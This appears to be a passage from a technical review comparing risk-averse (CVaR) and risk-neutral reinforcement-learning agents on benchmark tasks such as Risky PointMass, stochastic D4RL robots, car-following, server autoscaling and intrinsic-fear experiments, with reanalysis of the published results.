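The paper's appendix gives the zone's penalty both as a 10% chance per step of losing 50 points and as a 5% chance of losing 90. The commands in the code that Ma and colleagues released use a penalty of 90 and a probability setting of 0.95, which suggests they ran the second version. The expected loss per step is similar, at 5 points in the first version and 4.5 in the second.

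| Agent | Mean return | Median return | CVaR of returns, α = 0.1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, risk-neutral | −432.7 | −395.1 | −847.1 | 936 |
| CODAC, risk-averse | −456.0 | −433.4 | −686.6 | 348 |
| UDAC, risk-neutral | −580.7 | −458.5 | −759.6 | 593 |
| UDAC, risk-averse | −392.5 | −399.5 | −598.5 | 292 |

With CODAC, the risk-neutral agent had the higher mean, as its objective requires, but the difference of 23 points is only about one standard error, so the two means are effectively tied. The risk-neutral agent lost 42 to 47 points per episode to violations, and the risk-averse agent lost 16 or 17. The risk-neutral agent therefore lost 26 to 29 more points in expected penalties but about 50 fewer in travel. Taken at face value, it accepted the risk of violations for a small average gain.

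Judging by the map, going around the zone has a much smaller advantage in Risky Ant than in Risky PointMass. For an idealized walker that moves at constant speed from (0, 0), skirting the zone lowers the return by only about half as much as the expected penalty for walking through its center. From a start right behind the zone, it lowers the return by about four fifths as much. A perfect risk-neutral walker should therefore still go around, but a real controller that loses time when it turns could easily do better by going straight.

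UDAC's results differ from CODAC's. Its risk-neutral version had a mean 188 points below the risk-averse version's, so it clearly failed at its own objective, which is to maximize the mean. The extra violations account for only 14 or 15 of those points. The rest must come from slower or less reliable walking, which has little to do with attitudes to rare losses.

How well the robot walks matters a great deal in this task, because a robot that can't reach its destination may spend many steps in the zone without having chosen a shortcut. After 5,000 episodes, the data-collecting agent had a mean of −866 and 2,247 violations. Both versions of CODAC roughly halved that average loss. CQL had a mean of −968 and 1,854 violations, and Ma and colleagues report that it failed to reach the goal. Even risk-averse CODAC spent about 3.5 steps per episode in the zone, and its CVaR varied so much between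 seeds that its advantage in the tail is uncertain.

### Risk aversion with thin data

In offline learning, risk aversion can also guard against uncertainty due to missing data, which may explain why it sometimes improves the mean return. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) distinguish this uncertainty from randomness in the environment. They train several models of the environment on the same dataset. Where the data are thin, the models' predictions differ, and a risk-averse agent that samples from all of them treats these differences as additional risk.

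If both kinds of uncertainty are Gaussian, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ for the environment and $\sigma_E$ for the models' disagreement, and the value of the next state is linear with slope $K$, the CVaR of that value follows from the same Gaussian formula that WCSAC applies to costs. At α = 0.1 it is

$$V - 1.755\,|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2} ,$$

where $V$ is the value at the average prediction. With $K = 1$ and $\sigma_A = 3$, the deduction is 5.3 when the models agree perfectly. It rises to 8.8 when $\sigma_E = 4$. A risk-neutral agent deducts nothing in either case and may choose an action only because the models happen to overrate it.

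In a simulated HIV treatment task, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs whose effects vary at random, this risk-averse method had an average score of 73.5 and a CVaR of 53.9 at α = 0.1. Without risk aversion, the scores fell to 56.7 and 41.2, and the average varied by 30 points between seeds, so some training runs probably failed outright. RAMBO, a risk-neutral method with its own safeguard against sparse data, scored 73.3 and 52.5, almost the same as the risk-averse method. The gain in the average therefore seems to come from handling sparse data well rather than from avoiding random losses.

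This mechanism doesn't directly apply to the PointMass comparison. CODAC's critic learns a single return distribution, which does not include uncertainty from missing data, and both versions apply the same separate correction for rare actions. Risk aversion could still have helped in PointMass by making up for an underestimated penalty.

A risk-neutral agent trained on offline data can still get the higher average return. Rigter and colleagues also tested a currency task, in which the agent has to exchange 100 units before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. Their method averaged 99.7 without risk aversion, with a CVaR of 31.4, while the risk-averse version averaged 78.8, with a CVaR of 64.0. The same trade-off appears in a car task from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where the risk-neutral agent accelerated at full power despite a rare penalty and had the highest expected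 return but the lowest CVaR.

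## Running robots with random damage penalties

In Risky PointMass and Risky Ant, the agent can avoid the danger by choosing another route. In the running and walking tasks known as stochastic D4RL, the danger depends on how the robot moves, because going too fast or leaning too far risks a damage penalty. Speeding lowers the average return so much that a risk-neutral agent should slow down almost as much as a risk-averse one. Risk-averse agents have often done better in their worst episodes on these tasks, but risk-neutral agents did better in a substantial minority of comparisons.

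### Penalties for speeding and leaning

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded experience for offline learning. This section covers three of its robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged walker Walker2d. The Expert recordings come from a fully trained agent, and the Medium recordings come from an agent that earns about half the expert's return. The Mixed recordings contain everything the Medium agent experienced during training.

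*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* added random penalties to the recorded rewards and to the test environments. For HalfCheetah, the new reward is

$$R_t = \bar r_t - 70\,\mathbf{1}\{v_t > \bar v\}\,B_t ,$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the original reward, $v_t$ is the forward speed, and $B_t$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The speed limit $\bar v$ is 4 for Medium and Mixed data and 10 for Expert data. An episode lasts 200 steps.

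Walker2d has a 10% chance per step of losing 30 points when its body leans more than 0.5 radians, and Hopper has the same chance of losing 50 points beyond 0.1 radians. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the robot reaches twice its angle limit, which counts as a fall. Leaning earns nothing by itself and brings the robot closer to a fall, so even an agent that maximizes only its average return has good reason to stay upright.

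The agents that made the recordings never encountered these penalties, so their speeding is not evidence of how they would have treated the risk. The agents trained on the altered recordings have the penalties in their reward, so none is cost-blind.

### How much speed would justify the penalty

HalfCheetah's original reward is its forward speed minus a small deduction for motor use, so each extra unit of speed adds about one point per step. The expected penalty above the limit is $0.1 \times 70 = 7$ points per step. Sustained speeding therefore earns a higher expected reward than running just below the limit only above a speed of about 11 when the limit is 4, and above about 17 when it is 10.

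The recorded agents were not that fast. With penalties included, they averaged 344 points per episode in the Medium data and 727 in the Expert data, or 1.7 and 3.6 points per step. Even if they had exceeded the limit on every step, their average speeds could not have been much above 9 and 11. An agent that learns from these recordings therefore has no examples of sustained speeding that increases total reward.

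A few violations can still be worthwhile, because a running robot's speed fluctuates. If the speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the limit is 4, a risk-neutral agent does best at an average speed of about 3.1, where it breaks the limit on about 3% of steps.

A risk-averse agent should behave much the same. If the robot spends $k$ steps above the limit, its penalties average $7k$ points with a standard deviation of $21\sqrt{k}$. When $k$ is large, the penalties in the worst tenth of episodes average about

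$$7k + 37\sqrt{k} .$$

For a whole episode of speeding this gives about 1,920 points, compared with 1,400 on average. An agent that maximizes CVaR of returns at α = 0.1 would therefore need 9.6 extra units of speed, instead of 7, to justify sustained speeding, and the two objectives lead to different choices about it only between those values. They differ more over brief violations, because a single step above the limit is penalized by 7 points on average but by 70 in the worst tenth of cases, so the risk-averse agent should leave a wider margin.

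*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as a rare but catastrophic event, the robot breaking. The penalty is rare per step, but over an episode of speeding it works more like a recurring deduction from the reward. A robot that speeds throughout incurs it 20 times on average and keeps running, and the chance of avoiding it entirely is about one in 1.4 billion.

Speeding does raise the expected return in the car task from the same study. Full acceleration gets the car to its goal in 24 steps instead of 33, and each step carries a 10-point penalty. The car spends 13 steps above the limit, with an expected penalty of 5 points for each, so it saves about 90 points and loses an expected 65. The risk-neutral agent drove this way and averaged 79.8, with a CVaR of 15.6 at α = 0.1. The risk-averse agent stayed under the limit and scored 48.0 on both measures.

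### Results from the original study

The original study compares its risk-averse method, ORAAC, with a risk-neutral version of the same design and with BEAR, another risk-neutral offline method. From here on, CVaR is computed over returns, at α = 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Dataset | ORAAC mean | ORAAC CVaR | Risk-neutral version, mean | Risk-neutral version, CVaR | BEAR mean | BEAR CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
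| HalfCheetah-Medium | 331 | 214 | 341 | 66 | 312 | 15 |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 1,180 | 595 | 1,010 | 556 | 557 | 44 |
| Hopper-Medium | 1,482 | 1,416 | 1,098 | 1,008 | 1,575 | 1,252 |
| Hopper-Expert | 1,385 | 980 | 783 | 606 | 1,180 | 852 |
| Walker2d-Medium | 1,282 | 751 | 308 | 31 | 1,318 | 517 |
| Walker2d-Expert | 2,006 | 1,172 | 1,870 | 773 | 1,783 | 1,017 |

ORAAC had the best CVaR of the three agents in every comparison, and also the best mean on the Expert data. However, the study tested each agent at the point in training where its CVaR was highest, which may have lowered the risk-neutral agents' means.

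HalfCheetah-Medium comes closest to showing the effect of the objective alone, since ORAAC and its risk-neutral version had nearly the same mean. If penalties caused all the variation between episodes, the formula above implies that ORAAC exceeded the limit for about 10 steps per episode and the risk-neutral version for about 56. The risk-neutral version would then have lost about 320 more points in expected penalties, but earned back slightly more than that through speed. But a steady run just below the limit would earn close to 800 points, so neither agent was near the best policy for either objective.

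On Walker2d-Medium, the risk-neutral version lasted an average of 249 of 500 steps, compared with 397 for ORAAC. Falling over therefore caused much of its poor returns in the worst episodes, and also greatly lowered its mean return.

The study also plots how often the agents were in the penalized range. The risk-neutral version mostly kept the speeds and postures in the recordings. On HalfCheetah-Expert, however, it slowed down, which the study attributes to the recorded behavior's low average return once penalties are included. On Hopper-Expert, it overcorrected its lean and entered the penalized range on the other side, where there were few recordings to learn from.

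### Nine datasets and several reversals

Ma and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because the two versions of CODAC differ only in objective. They trained five seeds of each on nine datasets.

| Dataset | Risk-neutral mean | Risk-neutral CVaR | Risk-averse mean | Risk-averse CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 339 | −42 | 336 | −28 |
| HalfCheetah-Mixed | 348 | 149 | 396 | 239 |
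| HalfCheetah-Expert | 686 | 123 | 552 | 151 |
| Hopper-Medium | 994 | 953 | 1,014 | 976 |
| Hopper-Mixed | 1,484 | 1,458 | 1,551 | 1,450 |
| Hopper-Expert | 1,293 | 1,024 | 1,271 | 986 |
| Walker2d-Medium | 1,537 | 1,159 | 1,121 | 902 |
| Walker2d-Mixed | 359 | 106 | 450 | 261 |
| Walker2d-Expert | 2,170 | 2,035 | 2,057 | 1,889 |

The risk-averse version had the better CVaR on five datasets and the risk-neutral version on four. On six of the nine datasets, the same version did better on both measures.

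The reversal on Walker2d-Expert is far more certain than the one on Walker2d-Medium. On Expert, the risk-neutral agent's CVaR was 146 points higher, a difference of more than six standard errors, and its mean was also clearly higher. The risk-neutral agent had its largest apparent lead on Medium, at 417 points in the mean and 257 in CVaR, but the seeds varied so much that the CVaR difference was less than one standard error.

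On HalfCheetah-Expert, the risk-neutral agent's average score was 135 points higher and its tail score 28 points lower. The gain is about 1.7 standard errors and the loss is less than half of one, so this is weak evidence that the agent traded tail performance for a higher average.

### A violation rate of 54% or 11%

For HalfCheetah-Mixed, Ma and colleagues also report that the risk-neutral agent broke the speed limit on 54% of steps and the risk-averse agent on 11%. The risk-averse agent also had the higher mean return, 396 compared with 348. This fits the calculation above, in which speeding reduces the return.

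However, the violation rates come from one trained agent per method and ten episodes each, and they are inconsistent with the speeds published alongside them. A robot that exceeds a speed of 4 on 54% of steps averages at least 2.16 even if it stands still the rest of the time, but the reported average is 2.02. An average speed of 2.02 with violations on 54% of steps would also give a return of about −350 instead of 348. The tested agent may have been unusual, or the speed may be in different units.

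The returns provide another rough check on the published violation rates. Ma and colleagues used ten test episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is the worst of the ten returns. If penalties are the only source of variation, the gaps between mean and CVaR imply violations on about 12% of steps for the risk-averse agents and 19% for the risk-neutral ones. The risk-neutral agents probably sped more, but across all five seeds the difference may have been much smaller than the published rates suggest.

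On Walker2d-Mixed, the risk-averse agent violated the constraint on 15% of steps, compared with 9% for the risk-neutral agent, although the risk-averse agent had the better mean and CVaR over five seeds.

### Why training on CVaR can worsen the tail

Most of what lowers the mean return in these tasks also lowers CVaR, so the two move together. Speeding brings many penalties per episode, so it reduces the return in ordinary episodes as well as bad ones. A fall ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. An agent that learns a better gait therefore tends to improve on both measures, and an objective that doesn't target CVaR can still produce the higher CVaR if it trains the better runner.

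Training on the mean has an advantage here, because the mean is easier to estimate than CVaR. For normally distributed returns, estimating CVaR at α = 0.1 takes nearly four times as many episodes as estimating the mean with the same precision. Ma and colleagues suggest that the higher variance of CVaR estimates made training unstable for both CODAC and ORAAC on Walker2d-Medium. The same problem may have affected the original study, where ORAAC trained at α = 0.25 had a better CVaR at α = 0.1 on both HalfCheetah datasets than ORAAC trained at α = 0.1. On the other two robots, the version trained at 0.1 did better.

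Offline learning makes this worse, because a learned policy never matches the recorded behavior exactly. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, prove a bound on how much such a mismatch matters. Suppose each action in some situation has a score between $m$ and $M$. For two policies $p$ and $q$,

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(p) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(q)\big| \le \frac{M-m}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q) ,$$

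where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. At α = 0.1, the same mismatch can shift CVaR by up to ten times the limit for the mean.

The training objective also differs from the test. ORAAC and CODAC choose each action by the CVaR of the remaining return. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, point out that this need not maximize the CVaR of the whole episode, which also depends on what has happened so far. Methods that apply a risk measure again at every step can become far too cautious. At α = 0.1, such a measure would count the full 70-point penalty for every step above HalfCheetah's speed limit, or 14,000 points for an episode of speeding, although the worst tenth of such episodes lose only about 1,920.

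### Later comparisons

Moghimi and Ku trained agents to maximize a weighted sum of CVaR at α = 0.2 (80%) and the mean (20%). They compared these agents with risk-neutral ones built on the same methods, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

Trained on Medium data with a method called TD3BC, the risk-neutral agent had the better CVaR on HalfCheetah (43 compared with 39) and Hopper (57 compared with 43), while the risk-averse agent did better on Walker2d (82 compared with 70). None of these differences is much larger than the variation between seeds. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the low quantiles hurt the risk-averse agent.

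The result on HalfCheetah was clearer for agents that could practice in the environment. TD3, the version of the method for that setting, scored 82 on average with a CVaR of 76 when trained on the mean, and 98 with a CVaR of 93 when trained on the weighted sum. The risk-neutral agent had the lower mean, which was its own objective, even though it could collect fresh data, so gaps in a fixed dataset can't be the reason.

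Fukazawa and colleagues tested the same three robots on recordings with more varied behavior. FQL, a risk-neutral method that can imitate several distinct styles of movement, had a better CVaR than the older risk-averse methods, ORAAC and CODAC, on five of six datasets. One reason may be that ORAAC often strayed from its data. On HalfCheetah, about 29% of its actions were unlike anything recorded in similar situations, compared with 1% for RADAC, the paper's own risk-averse method. RADAC beat FQL on both mean and CVaR in all six datasets, so a risk-averse method does not have to perform worse than a risk-neutral one.

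One risk-neutral agent in the same experiments was too cautious. DiffusionQL, which like RADAC generates its actions with a diffusion model, kept HalfCheetah's speed close to zero on one dataset. It avoided violations but averaged −21 points, compared with 917 for RADAC. Fukazawa and colleagues think the large penalties lowered its value estimates near the speed limit.

Gong reports that a risk-averse planner did best in most settings on the damage-penalty tasks. The planner can switch between objectives without retraining, so using it to compare objectives would be cleaner than comparing two separately trained agents.

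Rigter and colleagues tested a related danger: random forces, like gusts of wind, that push Hopper and Walker2d and can knock them over. The loss comes from falling rather than from a damage penalty. On recordings from the whole training run of a partly trained agent, their risk-averse method had a better CVaR than every risk-neutral method tested in three of four settings. On a mixture of Medium and Expert recordings, the risk-neutral TD3BC did better than the risk-averse method in three of four. With strong gusts on Walker2d, TD3BC had a normalized CVaR of 60 and a mean of 107, compared with 11 and 50 for the risk-averse method. Rigter and colleagues connect this to their method's reliance on a learned model of the environment, since methods of this kind tend to do worse on data that mix different styles of behavior.

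## Rare emergency braking and sudden server load

A HalfCheetah agent can avoid any risk of the damage penalty by staying below the speed limit. In two further tasks from Greenberg and colleagues, the danger comes from the agent's surroundings, when another car brakes hard or a crowd of users arrives at once. The agent cannot eliminate this danger and can only choose how much safety margin to keep. The risk-neutral agents kept smaller margins than CeSoR, the risk-averse method that also solved the Guarded Maze. In the server task, the smaller margin was also better on average.

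### Following an erratic driver

In the driving game, the agent's car follows another car for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a maneuver at random. It drives straight with probability 0.35, accelerates with probability 0.3, decelerates with probability 0.248, changes lane with probability 0.1 and brakes hard with probability 0.002. An episode has 20 of these picks, so the chance of at least one emergency stop is

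$$1 - 0.998^{20} \approx 3.9\% .$$

The agent acts every half second but sees the leader's position and speed 0.7 seconds late, to simulate a driver's reaction time. It is rewarded for staying close behind the leader, in the same lane and at a similar speed. Greenberg and colleagues took these reward terms from earlier work, which had no explicit penalty for collisions, and added a penalty of 5 points for every time step on which the cars overlap. Driving close therefore earns reward in every episode but causes a collision in only a few.

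The risk-neutral driver followed somewhat more closely than CeSoR and had occasional accidents in testing. CeSoR, trained on the CVaR of returns at α = 0.01, used the gas and brake less and had no accidents. Its average loss in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the risk-neutral driver's. Greenberg and colleagues show the following distances and mean returns only in plots and don't state how much CeSoR's larger gap reduced its average return, so it is unclear whether the risk-neutral driver's closer following was a worthwhile risk or a mistake.

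Lack of data is an unlikely cause. A batch of 400 full-length episodes contains about 16 emergency stops, and training ran for 500 batches. The first episodes lasted only six seconds, so the total is between 1,600 and 8,000 stops. A series of ordinary decelerations can also lead the risk-neutral driver to hit the leader, as in one of the paper's examples. Four decelerations in a row occur in about 5% of episodes, slightly more often than an emergency stop.

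Standard CVaR training also failed here, producing a driver that stayed too far back and still had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral driver. Luo and colleagues later reran the game with ten seeds at α = 0.05 and found that both CeSoR and their own mixture method beat standard CVaR training on the mean and in the tail. They didn't include a risk-neutral driver, so only the original study supports the 28% figure, and its confidence intervals reflect variation between episodes rather than between seeds.

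### Four, five or eight servers

In the server task, the agent runs a web service for one simulated hour. About three requests arrive per second, and each server handles one per second on average. Once a minute the agent can add or remove one server, within a range of 3 to 10, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The return is

$$R = -\sum_i w_i \;-\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{3600} n_t ,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of seconds that request $i$ waits and $n_t$ is the number of servers in second $t$. One server therefore costs 7,200 points per hour.

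In about one of every 72 episodes (1.4%), a surge doubles the arrival rate to six requests per second without warning, and the rate then decays toward three over several minutes. All agents trained on 100 batches of 400 episodes. The risk-averse agents maximized CVaR at α = 0.01, which is the mean return over the worst 1% of episodes. For an agent with little spare capacity, almost all of those episodes should contain a surge.

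Greenberg and colleagues report the differences between the agents as percentages. With the risk-neutral agent's losses set to 100, they work out as follows:

| Agent | Usual number of servers | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (risk-neutral) | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| CeSoR | 5 | 107 | 56 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 8 | 160 | 67 |

The risk-neutral agent and CeSoR both added servers when a surge came, while the standard CVaR agent always ran eight. Because new servers take time to start, having one more running before a surge shortened the queue. Two minutes into a surge, when the first new server could be ready, about 180 requests would be waiting if the system had started with four servers, and about 60 if it had started with five. Six servers can handle six requests per second, so the standard CVaR agent kept more spare capacity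 than the surges required.

A rough calculation shows that the fifth server loses more points than it saves on average. By standard queueing formulas, the penalty for waiting in an ordinary hour is about 5,500 points with four servers and 1,300 with five. The fifth server therefore saves 4,200 points of waiting per hour but adds a 7,200-point penalty of its own, a net loss of about 3,000. With one surge every 72 hours, it would have to save more than 210,000 points per surge to make up for that loss. But even if the agent never added a server during the surge, four servers would lose only about 150,000 points to extra waiting.

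The risk-neutral agent therefore accepted a gamble that its objective favors. It also had a chance to learn the odds, since training contained somewhere between 140 and 560 surges. (This assumes that episodes grew from 15 to 60 minutes during training. The paper says seconds, but an agent that acts once a minute would have had almost nothing to do.)

### Left turns, merges and intersections

Other driving studies measure collisions at several risk levels, but collisions are much more common in them. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) trains a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. The car controls only its acceleration and can't tell in advance whether other drivers will yield, ignore it or speed up. A collision gives −50 points and an incomplete maneuver gives 0. A completed left turn gives $50\,e^{-n/50} + 10$ points,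 where $n$ is the number of steps it took.

Tang and colleagues trained a single network to drive at every risk level, with α as one of its inputs. They tested it in the training conditions and in six harder ones with faster or denser traffic, using 100 trials each. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision, as a range for the six harder conditions. DDPG is the risk-neutral method theirs is based on.

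| Conditions | α = 0.02 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, as in training | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Left turn, harder traffic | 0 | 0 | 0–3 | 15–26 | 6–20 |
| Merge, as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Merge, harder traffic | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 8–18 | 1–5 |

On the left turn, the car avoided collisions at the cautious settings and completed every trial. On the merge in harder traffic, the car at α = 0.02 completed 1% to 7% of its trials, so it avoided collisions mostly by not merging. DDPG completed at least 95%. When Tang and colleagues moved the trained network to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, the collision rate on the left turn was 0% at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 1.0.

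DDPG makes it harder to attribute these results to risk aversion, because it also maximizes expected return and never crashed in the training conditions. The collisions at α = 1.0 could still reflect a trade of safety for speed, since the reward penalizes collisions fairly lightly. A car that turns in 50 steps and crashes 15% of the time receives the same average reward as one that always turns safely in 101 steps. Whether the trade increased expected return depends on how much time it saved compared with DDPG, but Tang and colleagues compare completion times only between risk levels. It is also possible that one network learned the α = 1.0 setting badly.

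The risk levels may be mislabeled. The paper computes CVaR by subtracting $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$ standard deviations from the mean, but the Gaussian formula uses $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$. The printed version gives the correct CVaR for a worst fraction of $\Phi(\alpha)$. If the code uses it, the setting labeled 0.02 averages over the worst 51% of outcomes and the setting labeled 1.0 averages over the worst 84%. The 1.0 setting would then be slightly risk-averse instead of risk-neutral.

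Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured margin directly in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. They trained cars to cross intersections without traffic lights. Two of their agents, a risk-neutral version of SAC and one that maximized the CVaR of returns at α = 0.25, lacked the paper's added safety filter. An episode failed if it ended in a collision or a traffic violation.

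| Traffic | Agent | Failed episodes | Closest distance to another car | Average speed | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Risk-neutral | 15.2% | 3.1 m | 7.9 m/s | 90.9 |
| Ordinary | Risk-averse | 10.1% | 3.9 m | 7.8 m/s | 106.9 |
| Dense, left turn | Risk-neutral | 28.5% | 1.8 m | 8.1 m/s | 20.5 |
| Dense, left turn | Risk-averse | 15.5% | 3.3 m | 7.5 m/s | 45.2 |

The risk-averse car kept more distance, failed less often and had a higher mean return. Returns varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference in return, but nothing suggests that the risk-neutral car gained by driving closer. The short distances it kept look like a failure to maximize expected return. The two agents' critics also work differently, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only α within their full method. Violations were more common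 at α = 1.0, while a very low α made the car treat normal traffic as dangerous and freeze.

### Margin as a form of tail exposure

A simple model shows why an agent that maximizes its average return trims its margin, and how far. Let $m$ be the following distance in meters, and suppose each meter costs $k$ points per episode. With probability $p$ there is an emergency that requires some distance to survive. This distance varies exponentially with mean $s$, and the agent loses $L$ points if it has less. Its expected return, apart from a constant, is

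$$-km - p\,L\,e^{-m/s} ,$$

which is highest at

$$m^* = s \ln\frac{pL}{ks} .$$

With $k = 0.1$, $s = 5$, $L = 100$ and an emergency in 4% of episodes, the best distance for a risk-neutral agent is 10.4 meters, and it crashes in 0.5% of episodes. An agent that maximizes CVaR of returns keeps an extra $s \ln(1/\alpha)$ of distance. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this adds 23 meters and reduces crashes by a factor of 100.

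The crash probability at the risk-neutral optimum is $ks/L$, which doesn't depend on $p$. If emergencies become half as common, the risk-neutral driver shortens the gap to 6.9 meters and crashes exactly as often as before. This result is exact only for exponential emergencies and only until the margin reaches zero, but it is plausible that rarer emergencies generally make a thinner margin worthwhile.

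In the 96% of episodes without an emergency, each meter of distance the driver gives up adds 0.1 points and has no other effect. Similarly, running without the fourth and fifth servers in an ordinary hour makes queues slightly longer but improves the score. Even in a test of 100 episodes, the driver at 10.4 meters has a 61% chance of never crashing, and would then score 2.3 points more per episode than the cautious driver.

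Entering a marked hazard is much easier to notice. In Risky PointMass, every step inside the zone counts as a violation whether or not the agent receives the penalty, so a single episode can reveal the behavior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) includes a similar driving task, where a shortcut through three hazard cells is better on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. An observer can see which route the car takes, and ten drives have a 96% chance of including a crash. A short following distance has no such marker and looks like competent driving until the vehicle ahead brakes, so it is more like tail exposure than entering a hazard zone is.

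Someone who looked only at ordinary episodes or a small test would miss the danger, but emergency stops and surges occurred hundreds or thousands of times during training. The reward included penalties for collisions and waiting, so none of these agents was cost-blind. The server agent's choice of four servers makes sense given how much surges reduced its reward.

A designer can also penalize thin safety margins in ordinary episodes. Li and colleagues' reward deducts points whenever another car comes within two meters, even if there is no collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a measure of risk to a driving agent's reward. At a traffic density of 0.5, the collision rate fell from 42.5% with the simplest reward to 19.6% with the complete one.

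Testers can also measure margin without waiting for the rare event. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) recorded how far the driving system Autoware.Universe stayed behind another car while cruising, then made that car brake to a stop. Across 120 runs, the system always cruised at least 5.5 seconds behind the other car and stopped with at least 7.4 meters to spare. A similar test of the driving game's agents would start an emergency stop in every episode and record the gap just before it.

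## Catastrophes missing from the training sample

An agent may never encounter a dangerous event in training if the event is much rarer than the emergency stops and server surges, or if the sample is smaller, and its testers may miss the event too. The agent can then take a risk that is a bad choice even under its own objective, as the agents in Risky PointMass perhaps did.

### The chance of seeing nothing

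An event with probability $p$ per episode is absent from $n$ independent episodes with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} .$$

If each episode has a small probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is still about 37% after $1/p$ episodes and falls to 5% after about $3/p$. So when $n$ episodes contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For example, a hundred episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%.

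Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show at 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash. Rare losses also make the average return hard to estimate. A loss that is ten times as large and ten times as rare lowers the average by the same amount, but measuring that amount equally well takes about ten times as many episodes.

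CVaR has the same weakness, as the A/B example showed. At α = 0.01, an estimate from 400 episodes averages the four worst. Suppose a loss of $L$ occurs once in 1,000 episodes and every other outcome is mild. The loss makes up a tenth of the true worst 1%, so it should contribute $0.1L$ to the CVaR. But 67% of 400-episode batches contain no such loss, so its estimated contribution is zero. Another 27% contain exactly one, which gives an estimated contribution of $0.25L$.

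These errors cancel out over many batches, but the resulting policy updates may not. TRPO, for instance, limits how far a single batch can move the policy, however large the batch's losses. Two batches that favor the risky action can then outweigh one that contains the disaster.

### Forgetting rare disasters

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can later forget how. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), using deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the future return of each action and learn from a memory of past steps. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, they make up a shrinking share of that memory. If the memory holds only recent steps, it eventually contains no disasters at all. Later updates can then change the network's estimates near the danger, with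 no examples of disaster to correct them until the agent goes back and fails again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty is stored with the disaster and is lost with it.

In Adventure Seeker, the simplest task, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. At each step the player moves 0.01 left or right, with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If the player goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move left when above some threshold position and right otherwise. The deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

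The remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to disaster within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from two separate stores, so dangerous states remain half of its training data however rare they become. The DQN then learns toward the target

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s') ,$$

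where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the estimated future return and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues plot the number of failures over time and give few exact figures. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also did far better than the plain DQN in Cart-Pole. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster, the results were mixed:

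- **Asteroids:** it lost fewer lives and scored higher.
- **Seaquest:** it scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate.
- **Freeway:** it learned to score, while the plain DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes. The DQN had never learned the game, so forgetting can't explain this difference.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation in the simpler tasks either. Lipton and colleagues also replayed disasters to the ordinary DQN more often, which should have helped if missing data were the only problem, but the DQN did no better. The fear penalty also has the advantage of starting before the disaster, while the agent can still turn back. In Cart-Pole, five steps of warning often came too late, so the researchers used 20.

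Part of this cycle fits the definition of drift. As the network's estimates near the edge deteriorate, the risk of a fall grows, while the score may hold or improve because the player spends more time near the top. But this phase ends quickly because a player that always moves right falls off in every episode, usually within about 75 steps, which lowers the score and puts the disaster back in memory. In Cart-Pole the failure rate was constant, so there was no lasting rise in tail exposure. Forgetting could produce longer-lasting drift if the disaster occurred only once in 10,000 risky episodes, because many updates would pass before a correction. These experiments do not measure the risk between failures, so they show how drift could happen but not how large it gets.

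### Training with too few rare losses

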